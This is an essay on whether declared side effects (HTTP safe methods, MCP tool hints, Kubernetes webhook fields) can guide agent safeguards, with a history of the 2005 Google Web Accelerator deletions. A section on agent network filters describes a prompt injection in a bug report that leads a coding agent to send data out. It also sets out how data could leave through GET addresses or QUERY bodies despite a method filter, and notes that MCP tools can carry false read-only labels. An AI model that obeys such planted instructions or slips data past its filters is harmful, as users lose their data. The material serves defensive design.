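# Can declared side effects be trusted? HTTP safe methods, MCP tool annotations and Kubernetes webhook declarations

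## What a side-effect declaration is and why an agent safeguard would use one

A side-effect declaration is a machine-readable statement by the provider of an operation about whether calling it changes anything, whether repeating the call changes anything more, and whether the call destroys data. The practice is older than AI agents. HTTP, the protocol of the web, sorts its request types into those that only read and those that may write. Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster of machines, has a side-effect declaration for certain add-ons that inspect requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which AI applications call tools on separate servers, gained an optional set of declarations in March 2025. Within about a year, five proposals for additional or related declarations were open, according to MCP's maintainers on the project's blog.

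An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Suppose the model chooses a tool named `sync_contacts`, which runs on another company's server. The host, the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls, receives the tool's name, a prose description, the arguments it takes and perhaps a declaration of its side effects, but not its code. The tool might copy names into a local list, overwrite the company's address book or send an invitation to everybody in it. Before the call goes out, a safeguard in the host has to decide whether to run it, ask a person or refuse.

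The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes tools as "arbitrary code execution" and says a host must get the user's explicit consent before invoking any of them. A safeguard that followed this rule strictly would have little use for declarations, because it would ask every time. But an agent may make hundreds of calls in an afternoon, and a person who has clicked "allow" two hundred times has probably stopped reading the requests. According to the MCP blog post, developers of autonomous agents already treat confirmations as friction and rely instead on sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment). *Tools*, a page of the July 2026 revision, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and its security advice specifically recommends confirmation for "sensitive operations". A host that wants to ask mainly about sensitive operations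 must first identify them.

A declaration takes the least work to do that sorting, because the host only has to look up a value and apply a rule. The host can rarely read the source code of a tool that runs on somebody else's machine, and a trial run may cause the damage the safeguard is meant to prevent. Letting the model judge from the prose description helps less than it seems to, because the same provider wrote both the description and the declaration.

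### The vocabulary

*Annotations & input examples*, a documentation page for the web framework Nuxt, contains a typical declaration. Its example tool deletes a user account, and the declaration is a short block of hints next to the tool's code, including that the tool is destructive, idempotent and not read-only. The code that performs the deletion is separate, and the format does not ensure that the hints match it.

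A side effect is any change a call causes other than its response. When a tool deletes an account, the removal of the account's database row is a side effect, and so is any farewell email the system sends. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* uses the phrase more narrowly, to cover only the changes that an add-on makes outside the request it is inspecting.

A call's reach is broader than its side effects: it includes everything the call ends up changing or disclosing, along with whatever the provider's own systems trigger in turn. If the deleted account had a subscription, and a nightly job detects the missing account and tells the payment company to stop billing, the cancelled billing is part of the original call's reach. A tool that returns the salary list changes nothing, but the disclosure is part of its reach because the salaries are now in the model's context, and the model may pass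 them to another tool.

An operation is idempotent if making the same request several times has the same intended effect on the server as making it once. Setting a thermostat to 19 degrees is idempotent, unlike turning it up by one degree. MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, explains that a client can safely resend an idempotent request if it is unsure whether the first one arrived. Only the intended effect counts, so an operation can be idempotent even if the server writes a new log entry for each repeated request.

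Some operations have no declaration. A pessimistic default treats them as if they had the worst property that could be declared. For example, a host would ask for confirmation before running an unlabelled tool, just as it would for a tool that deletes things.

A system fails open if it proceeds when a check cannot be carried out, and fails closed if it refuses. Kubernetes has a setting for what happens when an add-on does not answer within its time limit. `Ignore` lets the request through, and `Fail`, the default, rejects it. Failing closed is different from a pessimistic default, which only fills in a missing value. For example, a host can assume that an unlabelled tool is destructive and still run it after one click from the user.

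Enforcement is a control that prevents an effect regardless of the operation's declaration. For example, if a tool's database credential permits only reading, a deletion fails no matter how the author labelled the tool.

### Read-only, idempotent, non-destructive

People use "safe" loosely for all three of these properties. A safeguard that does the same will make mistakes, as three small operations show.

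| Operation | Does it change anything? | Does a repeat change anything more? | Does it destroy anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting record 7, twice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appending a line to a log | Yes | Yes, it adds another line | No |
| Reading a file | No | No | No |

Deleting record 7 is idempotent because the database is in the same state after two calls as after one. The second call may return an error, since the record is already gone. The deletion is also destructive, so a safeguard can't use idempotence to judge whether the first call was a good idea. Even a retry can do harm if a colleague creates a new record 7 between the two calls, because it then deletes the colleague's work.

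Appending a log line has the opposite profile. It destroys nothing, but a program stuck in a retry loop will fill the log with duplicates. Charging a credit card also adds a record without erasing any data, but duplicate charges do more harm than duplicate log lines. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations*, a page of developer documentation, makes the same distinction. A tool whose author declares it non-destructive performs "only additive updates", which can still be expensive.

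Reading a file raises little concern about changes. Any risk comes from what it discloses, and none of the table's columns covers disclosure.

HTTP has declarations for the first two columns but not the third. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list of request types, has columns for "Safe" and "Idempotent". It lists both COPY and DELETE as "no" for safe and "yes" for idempotent, so a program that had only those two values could not distinguish duplicating a document from removing it. MCP has a separate hint for destructiveness, and a host that reads it can treat the two operations differently.

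### Who declares, who reads, and what the reader does

In HTTP, the standard and the website's developer both contribute to the declaration. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the standard, which defines each method, the verb at the head of a request, such as GET to fetch a page or DELETE to remove something. The developer then chooses which method triggers which operation, and so declares what the operation does. Browsers and other programs that send or relay requests act on the method without knowing anything about the site. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* gives the example of prefetching, in which a browser may fetch a page before the user asks for it because GET is safe, meaning that it is defined as essentially read-only. If a method is idempotent, programs may retry the request automatically. These permissions are useful enough that the IETF has drafted another method, QUERY,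 for requests that carry content, as a POST does, but are safe and idempotent.

In Kubernetes, the declaration describes an admission webhook, an external service that the central API server can call to check or alter a request to change the cluster before storing the result. Most webhooks act only on the request they receive, but some also change things elsewhere, for instance by adding each new workload to an outside inventory. Whoever configures a webhook states in the `sideEffects` field whether calling it has such effects. The API server reads this field when a user asks for a dry run, in which the request goes through the server's checks but the result is not stored. A webhook that wrote to the inventory during a dry run would record a workload that does not exist. If the field does not declare that calling the webhook in a dry run has no side effects, the API server fails the dry run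 without calling the webhook.

In MCP, a server developer can attach up to four hints to each tool, declaring whether it is read-only, destructive or idempotent, and whether it interacts with an open world of outside parties. The protocol's maintainers match each hint to something a host might do. It could skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and check more carefully what an open-world tool returns. Hosts don't have to do any of this. Under the specification, each host decides how much weight to give a hint, but hints from an untrusted server count as untrusted.

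The risk of relying on a declaration depends on who relies on it. A Kubernetes user whose dry run is refused can't preview the change. If a host skips a confirmation dialog because of a wrong hint, it may remove a person's last chance to stop the call.

### How a declaration can fail

A declaration can be missing. The maintainers of MCP acknowledge that many servers ship without any annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the specification's pessimistic defaults. An HTTP request always names a method, so its declaration is never strictly missing, but developers have long used POST for operations about which they promise nothing. Holtman (1998), in *The Safe Response Header Field*, noted that programs treat POST requests as unsafe by default, and proposed a header with which a server could mark particular ones as safe to repeat. His proposal addressed a problem with every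 pessimistic default, which is that harmless operations get the same treatment as dangerous ones. When most tools carry no label, a host that assumes the worst about all of them again has to ask for approval every time.

A declaration can be false without anyone intending it. A developer might copy code from a tool that lists invoices to one that approves them and leave the label `readOnlyHint: true` in place. Or the label might be correct until somebody changes the listing tool so that it also marks each invoice as seen. MCP allows a server's list of tools to vary over time, and a server can notify hosts when the list changes, but new code behind an unchanged entry doesn't call for a notification. A declaration can also be deliberately false. As the MCP maintainers point out, a malicious author can label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files anyway.

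The remaining kind of failure is a declaration that is true but omits the effect that matters. An HTTP PUT request replaces the content at one address, but the IETF's *RFC 9110*, the current definition of HTTP, allows the request to have side effects at other addresses. In its example, when somebody overwrites the "current version" of an article, the server may also create a new entry in the version history and add links between the entries. The PUT method describes only the replacement. The gap is worse when the risk is disclosure. A tool that searches a mailbox is truthfully read-only, but no label on it could show whether it is dangerous, because that depends on what else the agent can do in the same session, above all on whether another tool can send the results to a stranger.

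These failures need different remedies. A pessimistic default handles a missing declaration but not a false one, because a false declaration looks like any other. Knowing that the provider is honest helps against deliberate falsehood, helps less against mistakes, and hardly helps when the declaration is true but too narrow, because an honest provider can only fill in the fields that exist. Enforcement does not depend on the declaration in any of these cases, but somebody has to know in advance which effects to prevent.

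### Four views of what a declaration is worth

The people who write and use these standards disagree about how much a reader can infer from a declaration, and their positions fall into four groups.

One view is that a declaration is a contract that assigns responsibility. Under the HTTP standard that Rose (2017) quoted in a mailing-list discussion of a later draft, a client that sent a read-only request "cannot be held accountable" for anything else the server did. A second view is that a declaration is a condition for proceeding, so an operation does not run without the required one, as with Kubernetes webhooks in a dry run. A third, found in MCP's specification, is that a declaration is a hint, only as trustworthy as its source. The last view is that a declaration is not a security boundary, because a label cannot stop code from doing anything, so any guarantee has to come from enforcement.

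## The view that a declaration is a contract: HTTP safe and idempotent methods

HTTP is the best case for the contract view. Each request begins with a method, and under the IETF's *RFC 9110*, a standard method ought to mean the same thing at every address. A site can decide which methods to accept at each address, but it can't redefine them.

### What each method means

A safe request is essentially read-only. The client (the browser or other program making the request) neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method also should not cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on the server. All safe methods are also idempotent, because a client that repeats a safe request is still asking for no change.

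The table covers the eight methods in RFC 9110, plus PATCH, which MDN's *HTTP request methods* also lists, and QUERY, which the IETF standardised in June 2026.

| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | The current content at an address | Yes | Yes |
| HEAD | The same as GET, without the content itself | Yes | Yes |
| OPTIONS | A description of the communication options | Yes | Yes |
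| TRACE | An echo of the request, for testing | Yes | Yes |
| QUERY | The result of a query enclosed in the request | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Replacement of the content at an address | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Removal of whatever the address currently offers | No | Yes |
| POST | Processing of the enclosed data by the site's own rules | No | No |
| PATCH | A partial change to the content at an address | No | No |
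| CONNECT | A tunnel to another server | No | No |

A POST request can be as harmless as a search, but the method doesn't declare whether a request is safe or idempotent. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) therefore lists POST as "potentially no" for both properties. A DELETE request asks the server to detach an address from its current function, but the server may keep the underlying data, so DELETE doesn't reliably declare that anything will be destroyed.

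### From "should never" to "MUST"

The wording of the commitment changed between 1996 and 1999. Connected's *Safe Methods*, an online copy of a passage from the 1996 text of HTTP/1.0, says that GET and HEAD "should never" have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval. Fielding's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, the 1999 standard also known as RFC 2616, changed this to "SHOULD NOT". In IETF documents, the capitalised phrase is defined to permit exceptions for people who have a good reason and have considered the consequences, whereas "MUST NOT" permits none. A developer who put a delete button behind a GET link could therefore claim to have had a good reason. Developers argued about this passage after a Google prefetching tool deleted people's data in 2005, as Bicking's *GWA and RFC 2616* recorded at the time.

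RFC 9110 closes most of that gap by assigning the duty to the resource owner. Its example is web-based editing software that puts the action into the address, as in `page?do=delete`. If the purpose of such an address is to perform an unsafe action, the resource owner "MUST disable or disallow that action" for requests that use a safe method. RFC 2616 described only a convention about what GET and HEAD signify, and did not require the resource owner to do anything about such addresses.

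The definition of idempotence also changed to a narrower commitment. Under RFC 2616, a method was idempotent if many identical requests had the same side effects as one. Read literally, this meant that a server that logged each DELETE separately broke the rule. RFC 9110 requires only the intended effects to be the same. Safety and idempotence now both describe what the client asked for and don't restrict the server's other behaviour.

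### Who is answerable for the damage

The definition of a safe method does not prevent a server from doing something harmful when it receives a request that uses one. But under RFC 9110, the client is not accountable for that harm, because it did not request the additional behaviour.

The standard gives two examples of safe requests with side effects. Most servers add a line to a log after every request, and the log may eventually fill the disk and bring the server down. A click on an advertisement is usually a safe request, and it often charges the advertiser's account. An agent that opened every advertisement on a page would therefore spend other people's money without sending an unsafe request. RFC 2616 said more bluntly that "it is not possible to ensure" that a GET has no side effects, and added that they are a feature of some dynamic resources.

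In a 1996 mailing-list message, Fielding, one of HTTP's principal authors, explained that the section reads like a legal text because "it is legalese, and is intended to be treated as such". He wrote that its purpose was to protect users, whatever a site's developer intended. A person can follow a link without first working out what the server will do, because whoever built the site is at fault if following the link deletes something.

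But this protects only against blame. Suppose a search engine's crawler follows a `page?do=delete` link on a small company's wiki and deletes the page. The crawler's operator has done nothing wrong and the wiki's owner has violated a MUST requirement, but the IETF can't fine the owner or take the wiki offline. The clause helps afterwards by settling who ought to repair the software, but it prevents harm only by giving owners a motive to get their methods right beforehand.

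That motive is probably strongest on public pages, where a crawler will eventually find any link that deletes things. But crawlers don't usually log in, so a delete link inside a members' area can go unnoticed for years. An agent working in its user's account does visit those pages.

### What people have built on it

RFC 9110 says the purpose of distinguishing safe methods from unsafe ones is to support crawling and prefetching. Operators of crawlers and prefetchers want software to follow links on millions of sites, and they can't ask each owner which links are harmless. But Google's crawlers also use unsafe methods, according to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*. They send POST as well as GET, and they send PUT, PATCH and DELETE when the JavaScript on a page makes such requests during rendering. HEAD, OPTIONS, PUT, PATCH and DELETE together make up less than 1.5% of the crawlers' requests.

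Caching depends on the same commitment. A cache stores a response and gives it to the next client that asks, without contacting the original server. This works if the second request would have changed nothing. If a site uses GET for an action, a cache can stop the action from happening. A person who clicks "unsubscribe" may receive a stored confirmation page but stay on the mailing list, because the request never reached the server. The standard prevents this for POST by forbidding caches to answer a POST with the response to an earlier one, since the new request might be unsafe and the server has to receive it.

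A client can automatically retry a request if its method is idempotent, even if the method isn't safe. If the connection drops during a PUT, the client can resend it. It should not resend a POST unless it has some other way to know that a repeat is harmless or that the first request never took effect. A proxy, which relays requests for others, must not retry non-idempotent requests at all. Some clients still resend a POST on weaker evidence, such as an idle connection closing before any part of a response has come back.

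Retrying a whole task is riskier than retrying one request. RFC 2616 warns that a sequence of idempotent requests may not itself be idempotent. Suppose an agent reads a price of 100 with GET, adds 10% and writes 110 with PUT. Either request can safely be repeated alone. But if the agent crashes after the PUT and restarts the task, it reads 110 and writes 121. A safeguard that checks only the method of each request would approve every step.

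Browsers also rely on safe methods for security. After a user logs in to a site, the browser stores a cookie and attaches it to later requests to that site. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as the user's bank, which accepts the request as the user's own because it carries the cookie. A site can limit this attack by marking its cookie `SameSite=Lax`. The browser then generally attaches the cookie to a request from another site only if the user is moving to a new page and the method is safe. A forged transfer that uses POST therefore arrives without the cookie, but a user who follows an ordinary link to the bank is still logged in.

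*Cookies* (2025), the IETF's specification for this mechanism, takes its list of safe methods directly from RFC 9110. Some rule about methods is needed because, as the web standards body W3C points out, blocking third-party cookies still lets a hostile page submit a POST form with the user's cookies attached. But the rule works only if the bank chooses its methods correctly. If the bank makes transfers by GET, the browser sends the cookie when the customer follows a forged link, and the customer loses money because of a choice the bank made.

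The IETF trusts the arrangement enough to rely on it in its rules for early data, a feature of the TLS 1.3 encryption protocol. Normally a client and server exchange messages to set up encryption before the client sends its first request. If they have connected recently, early data lets the client send that request immediately, which saves one or two round trips. However, an attacker may be able to capture the request and send it again. *Using Early Data in HTTP* (Thomson, Nottingham and Tarreau, 2018) allows clients to send requests this way if the method is safe, and forbids it if the method is unsafe or the client doesn't know whether it is safe.

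The rules for the server are stricter. Thomson and colleagues write that some resources produce side effects with safe methods, so a method's safety "cannot be universally relied upon". They recommend that servers let the people who run each resource state whether early data is acceptable there. Without such a statement, the server has to reject early data or wait until the setup is complete before processing the request. It can also return a "Too Early" response, which tells the client to try again later. The client usually has nothing better to go by than the method, but the server's operators can find out what a request does, and Thomson and colleagues expect them to use that knowledge.

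### What QUERY adds

For most of HTTP's history, there was no good way to declare that a request with a lot of input was safe. A complicated search may not fit into a web address, so developers send it by POST and lose the declaration that it is only a search. In 1998, Holtman proposed a `Safe` response header that would have restored that declaration. But Masinter (2002) recalled that the working group had no consensus that anyone wanted to know whether a POST was safe, and the header remained experimental.

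QUERY, the IETF's second attempt, became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026 as RFC 10008. A QUERY request carries its input in the body, yet caches can store the answers and clients can retry after a lost connection. Reschke and colleagues also mention a privacy advantage, since intermediaries are more likely to log a web address than the content of a request.

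For a safeguard, the more important difference from Holtman's header is that a proxy can read the word QUERY in the request before forwarding it. The header came with the response, so a client learned that a request was harmless only after sending it. False declarations may also be rarer with QUERY, because a server accepts it only where a developer has recently and deliberately added it, while old sites have many GET addresses that were written without thinking about safety. Developers can still make mistakes with a new method.

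So far QUERY mostly concerns toolmakers. InfoQ (2026) reported in September that a widely used Rust HTTP library had merged support for QUERY and that several other projects were tracking it, but expected real adoption to take years. Until then, many harmless searches will still look like possible writes.

### Why bind anybody at all?

Despite these exceptions, the method is more than a guess about what the server does. *Building Protocols with HTTP* (Nottingham, 2022) attributes much of HTTP's value to its generic semantics, meaning that its elements can apply to any resource and don't depend on a particular application. A retry library written in 2015 can handle a PUT to a service launched today, even if the developers of the two have never heard of each other's work. If every site defined its own verbs, the library's author would need a separate agreement with each site, and there would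 be no general-purpose caches or crawlers.

Shared definitions of the methods aren't enough for this, because someone also has to bear the risk that a request does something other than its method indicates. If clients bore it, the author of a retry library would be responsible for every duplicate order caused by a badly built online shop, and would sensibly switch automatic retries off. RFC 9110 assigns the risk to the resource owner. As it notes about PUT, the exact effect of a request is known only on the server side, so the owner is the one who can inspect the code and correct it. This seems to me the right choice if the risk has to be assigned to one party in advance.

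The arrangement assumes that the owner cares about being at fault. A bank or a software company usually does, but a standard can't make the operator of a hostile site care.

### Limiting an agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS

RFC 9110 defines safe methods partly so that a program can restrict its automatic use of unsafe ones while it handles untrusted content. An AI agent reading web pages fits that description, and at least one company has built the restriction into a product. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* documents the settings for the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent. Setup scripts run with full internet access, but by default the system switches it off before the agent starts work. A user can switch it back on, choose which domains the agent may contact, and limit its requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, called the approach sensible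 when it appeared in 2025. He singled out the default and the domain list, neither of which depends on what a method means.

The filter reads the method of each outgoing request and refuses any whose method is not on the list. On an encrypted connection the method is encrypted too, and a proxy can read only the CONNECT request for a tunnel. It must either decrypt the traffic or refuse the tunnel. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, describes a similar "limited" mode in the version of Codex that runs on a user's own machine. That mode disables SOCKS5, another way of tunnelling traffic, because the proxy can't inspect the traffic to check whether an operation is read-only.

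The filter would stop OpenAI's example of an attack, in which hidden instructions in a bug report get the agent to run a command that uses POST to send the latest commit message to an outside server. It would also stop an agent from posting a comment or placing an order through any interface that uses methods as the standard intends. It would block some harmless work too. Git, the usual tool for managing source code, uses POST even to download a repository from GitHub over the web.

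The proxy controls which methods leave the machine, but whether a GET changes anything still depends on the owner of each site. If an agent with its user's login follows a link that approves an invoice, the proxy allows the request because it is a GET. The accountability clause then places the fault with the site's developer, but it doesn't undo the approval.

Disclosure is the larger gap because it doesn't require anyone to break the contract. The attacker in OpenAI's example could rewrite the command to put the commit message after a question mark in the address of a GET request, then read it in the server's log. Reschke and colleagues mention that HTTP recommends that software support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes. That is enough for a set of passwords or about a thousand words of text, and the agent can send more than one request. The attacker's server need not change anything, so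 the request is as safe as its method declares.

The domain list prevents this, provided that it contains no server whose incoming requests an attacker can read. The method filter gives real but imperfect protection against unwanted changes on a domain whose owner the user has reason to trust, but it gives almost no protection on a hostile domain, where the harm comes from what the agent sends.

QUERY will make it harder to choose which HTTP methods to allow. OpenAI's list leaves it out, so an agent restricted to that list can't use it even for a harmless search. If a vendor allows QUERY because the standard defines it as safe, the agent can run those searches, but an attacker can also put stolen data in the request body, which QUERY is designed to carry, instead of having to fit it into a URL.

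## Google Web Accelerator in 2005: what happened when software relied on the contract

On Wednesday 4 May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a free program that sped up browsing by requesting pages in advance. Gupta (2005), in *Google Tests Tool To Speed Up Internet*, reported that it worked with Firefox and Internet Explorer and showed users how much time it had saved. While a user read one page, the program selected links on it and fetched the linked pages with GET. If the user then clicked one of those links, the program showed the stored copy.

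Google Web Accelerator prefetched links without asking each website for permission, because HTTP defines GET as safe. Search engine crawlers had long fetched links on the same basis, but mostly on public pages. Web Accelerator ran on the user's computer and could reach the same pages as the user, including those behind a login.

In the same week, the Chicago software company 37signals launched Backpack, a web application for organising personal information. On 5 May, a few Backpack users reported that their pages were "disappearing". The company traced the problem to Web Accelerator and warned other developers the next day in *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), on its blog, Signal v. Noise. Gruber (2005) identified the post's author as Jason Fried, the company's president. Fried also spoke to Hicks (2005), who reported in *Google's Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that a few users had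 complained of deleted accounts on Backpack and Basecamp, another 37signals product. The company blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of identifying it as the cause.

### How opening a page could delete something

Suppose a user logged in to Backpack and opened a page with a "delete" link next to an item. The server was written to delete the item when it received a GET request for the link's address. Web Accelerator requested that address in the background and sent the user's login cookie with the request. In the program's privacy notice, Google (2005) acknowledged that it temporarily stored cookies from other companies' sites. Because the cookie was valid, the server deleted the item.

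Many developers had protected such links with a JavaScript dialog that read "Are you sure?" A browser runs this kind of script when somebody clicks the link, and it cancels the request if the user says no. As Lefkowitz explained in *Google Web Accelerator == Pitiless Enforcer of Web Design Patterns*, the accelerator extracted the links from the page and downloaded what they pointed to, and it did not interpret JavaScript. Because it did not click the links, the dialog never appeared. Fried described this as Google ignoring the dialogs and performing the action anyway. The confirmation existed only in the page, so any program that sent the request directly bypassed it.

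In a comment under the Signal v. Noise post, David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails and one of Backpack's developers, wrote that areas behind a login had been a safe haven from crawlers, so many developers had felt free to use GET for actions there. Readers of his own blog reminded him that he had already seen a smaller version of the problem. Crawlers had been undoing edits on the public site of Instiki, his wiki software, because its "revert" link used GET, though those edits could be recovered.

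### The links Google decided not to trust

According to Google's help page for website owners, Web Accelerator "only prefetches links that should have no side effects". Deaton (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, quoted the page to a mailing list for WordPress developers. The page cited HTTP's definition of GET as safe but gave two exceptions: in practice, the program skipped encrypted pages and any address with query parameters (the part after a question mark).

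Deaton's message dates from October 2005, but the version that reached Backpack in May probably had both exceptions. On 6 May, Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the program ignored links with a question mark. A reader said the same that day in a comment on Gregorio's *I'm sorry, I can't kiss it and make it better* (2005). *Google Web Accelerator - Let Google Watch You Do Everything* (2005), a blog post from the week of the launch, quoted a privacy policy under which encrypted requests did not pass through Google. Google's May instructions for website owners also ruled out prefetching encrypted requests.

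Some evidence contradicts this dating. One commenter on the 37signals post believed that the program fetched addresses with question marks, and Bicking (2005), in *Google at it again*, credited the rule to a new version released in October. Mayer was better placed to know than either of them, although Google could have added the rule in the two days between the launch and her interview.

The question-mark rule shows that Google did not fully trust the declaration that GET is safe. HTTP's definition covers addresses with and without a question mark, so a company that fully trusted it would have had no safety reason to treat them differently. The 1999 HTTP standard also made an exception for addresses with question marks. Because some applications had traditionally used GET with these addresses for operations with significant side effects, the standard barred caches from treating the responses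 as fresh unless the server gave an explicit expiry time. There are also reasons unrelated to safety for skipping such addresses. Willison's *Mozilla prefetching* quoted Mozilla's explanation that its own, earlier feature skipped them because browsers often can't reuse the resulting pages from their cache. But Mayer's explanation was that a link that performed a function like a deletion would typically contain a question mark. Google therefore knew that some GET links deleted things, and it tried to guess which ones. The encryption exception is weaker evidence of distrust, because Google also had privacy reasons for keeping encrypted traffic off its servers.

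The guess depended on how developers wrote their addresses, and that was changing. An older application might delete an account through `account?action=delete&id=121`, while a newer one might use `account/delete/121`. According to a reader comment under Slashdot's *Google Accelerator* (2005), Backpack used the newer style, in which case its delete links would have passed Google's filter. The comment is unconfirmed, but it fits a test that another developer described under the 37signals post. He ran the accelerator on a trial copy of phpMyAdmin, a database tool, and it deleted nothing, although Heinemeier Hansson had warned that it could instantly wipe a database there. The developer suspected that the question marks in phpMyAdmin's addresses had protected it.

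Even when Google's rule worked, it made the program skip many harmless pages that it could have made faster, because search pages commonly put the search terms after a question mark. Mayer conceded to Hicks that Google's assumption about question marks might be wrong, in which case the company would have to redesign how it chose links.

### How strong the evidence of damage is

These reports contain no count more exact than Fried's "a few users." A commenter on the 37signals post wrote that the accelerator had deleted "some of our very important leads" from his company's database. Mike Rumble, a British web programmer, told Hicks that he could not use his email because the program apparently fetched the sign-out link as soon as he signed in. Other developers tried and failed to reproduce the deletions on their own sites. Mayer at first called most of the reports she had seen unsubstantiated.

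Some of the confusion came from a separate fault. Google confirmed that, at as many as five sites, the accelerator was showing people stored pages with other users' names on them. One commenter suggested that this explained the missing Backpack data, because a stranger could have clicked "delete" on somebody else's page. But Mayer said that people who saw such a page did not have the cookies needed to act as the other user. The 37signals explanation is better because it does not depend on leaked cookies, and because the question-mark rule accounts for most of the failed tests.

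The case shows that an old declaration was false often enough for one program to destroy data within about a day of its release. The rule about GET had been public for nine years, and one commenter quoted a programming textbook that warned against using GET to place an order or update a database. Yet two other commenters, both web application developers, admitted that they had never read the HTTP standard, and one of them had never come across the word "idempotent". Google's own products broke the rule too, according to *GWA is the new net SUV*, a blog post from May 2005 that gave Blogger as an example.

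The reports don't show what proportion of GET links were unsafe, because they don't count the links the accelerator fetched or the ones that changed something. Even a low proportion would have been enough to cause trouble. If one link in ten thousand deleted something, a program that fetched a million would cause a hundred deletions. The proportion was probably higher behind logins than on public pages, because developers had expected only people to visit pages that required a login.

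### Who was at fault

Lefkowitz and several others argued that applications that deleted things through GET had been broken all along. When common usage conflicts with the standard, Lefkowitz wrote, "it's common usage that's wrong". He called Google's assumption naive and thought any web developer with ten minutes' experience could have told the company so, but he found it hard to fault Google for following the rules. Shiflett, in *Google Web Accelerator and PHP*, likewise blamed the developers who were complaining. Bill de hÓra, commenting on the 37signals post, argued that whoever put an action behind a GET is responsible for its side effects, not the client.

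Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, replied that the standard allowed exceptions, because it only said that GET "SHOULD NOT" take an action. He thought that putting delete links behind a login was "a perfectly acceptable compromise". He changed his mind when readers pointed out that cross-site request forgery could trigger those links even without Google's program. He still believed the wording protected developers who had thought long and hard about an unsafe GET, but said anyone who had overlooked security and caching had not thought hard enough. Few of the developers who used GET for deletions seem to have considered either, so in practice the wording protects few of them.

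Bicking thought the wording hardly mattered. In *Breaking the Web We Have*, he argued that software has to suit the web that exists, and that if Google's program broke things that had worked before, it was the program that was broken. He also complained that HTML gave developers no way to make an ordinary link send a POST, so they had to use a form with a button or JavaScript. In October, he added that many old applications had nobody maintaining them, so it was unrealistic to expect repairs.

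Heinemeier Hansson wanted Google to withdraw the program. In *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, published on 6 May, he compared Google to a carmaker with a dangerous model on the road. Google stopped offering the download within days but cited capacity as the reason, according to MediaPost's *Google Puts Brakes on Accelerator* (2005). When the program returned in October, Heinemeier Hansson complained again, and Tilkov's *GWA vs. RoR* (2005) pointed readers to three replies that explained why he was wrong.

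Much of this argument confused the question of who should repair the software with whether Google should have released the program in that form. Lefkowitz and de hÓra were right about who should repair the software, and Heinemeier Hansson soon agreed in substance. His *Google: Recall, Developers: Improve* (2005), posted on 7 May, accepted that POST was the better way to change data. Bicking had the stronger case about the release. Google's own exceptions show that it expected some GET links to be unsafe, and a company can comply with a standard and still cause harm that it had reason to expect.

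The standard excuses Google less completely than Google's defenders suggested. Under the 1999 text, the *user* can't be held accountable for side effects they did not request. Under the same section, client developers should take care to let users know about actions that might have unexpected significance. Backpack's users couldn't know, because the requests went out in the background, and they bore the loss though they had written neither program. In *Google Web Accelerator vs Rails*, Ascher (2005) hoped that Google would make the program less destructive for the users' sake while upholding the standard, and that the Rails developers would find a way around its limitations.

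### What developers did about it

The quickest remedy was to block the accelerator. It marked its advance requests with the header `X-moz: prefetch`, so a server could recognise them and return an error. 37signals did this, and Bicking published a three-line version for the Apache web server. But a server that relies on the header is trusting the client's declaration, which can also fail. In October, Andrews (2005) warned WordPress developers in *Google Web Accelerator* that the new version no longer sent the header. Google attributed this to a bug in one kind of prefetching and began to release a fix. Some developers instead blocked requests from Google's network addresses, which would work only until Google changed them. Neither block would stop a different program that followed links with a user's cookies.

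Moving deletions to POST protects against any program that does not send POST requests automatically. Backpack made the change on 6 May, and Heinemeier Hansson announced that the next version of Rails would let developers create ordinary-looking links that used JavaScript to send a POST. The change is complete only if the server also refuses to delete anything in response to a GET. Otherwise, a program that ignores JavaScript can still request the link's address and trigger the deletion.

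Some developers had left their servers open to deletion by GET without realising it. Shiflett warned that some common ways of reading input in PHP, a language for writing web applications, accept the same values from a GET as from a POST. A commenter on the 37signals post described a similar feature in Fusebox, a web framework, which treated data in a link as if it had come from a form. A developer who used either could build a proper POST form for deletions and still have a server that deleted on GET.

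POST does not suit every link with a side effect. Bicking's example was an email program that marks a message as read when the user opens it. Opening a message is a retrieval and ought to use GET, but if software fetches every message in advance, the user can't tell which ones are new. Another developer's application locked a record against other users when someone opened it, so prefetching could have locked all the records at once. Several commenters also worried about the server load from prefetching pages that nobody would read.

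Prefetching only the pages that developers have marked for it would avoid these problems. Mozilla's browser already largely did this. A developer could add a `<link rel="prefetch">` tag naming a page to fetch early, and with a few exceptions the browser prefetched nothing else. Bicking thought this worked fine. Google's accelerator supported the tag too, but it also prefetched ordinary links, and Google's instructions were unclear enough that some developers insisted for days that it prefetched only tagged pages.

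The tag is a better basis for action than the method, because a developer adds it to mark a particular page as acceptable to fetch early. That developer has at least considered prefetching, whereas links send GET by default. The drawback is that pages without the tag load no faster, and in 2005 that would have been most of the web. Google's approach benefited users from the first day, which may be why the company chose it.

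### The same mistake in email

A similar problem later affected mailing lists. Senders of bulk email can put an unsubscribe web address in a message's header, the technical information sent with the text, so that a mail program can show its own "unsubscribe" button. Anti-spam software often fetches every web address in a message to check whether it is dangerous. If a GET request to the unsubscribe address ended the subscription, the software removed people from lists they wanted to stay on.

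Senders could not reliably distinguish a scanner's request from a person's, so many made the unsubscribe address open a page with a confirmation button, which scanners did not press. This protected subscribers but prevented mail programs from offering one-click unsubscribe.

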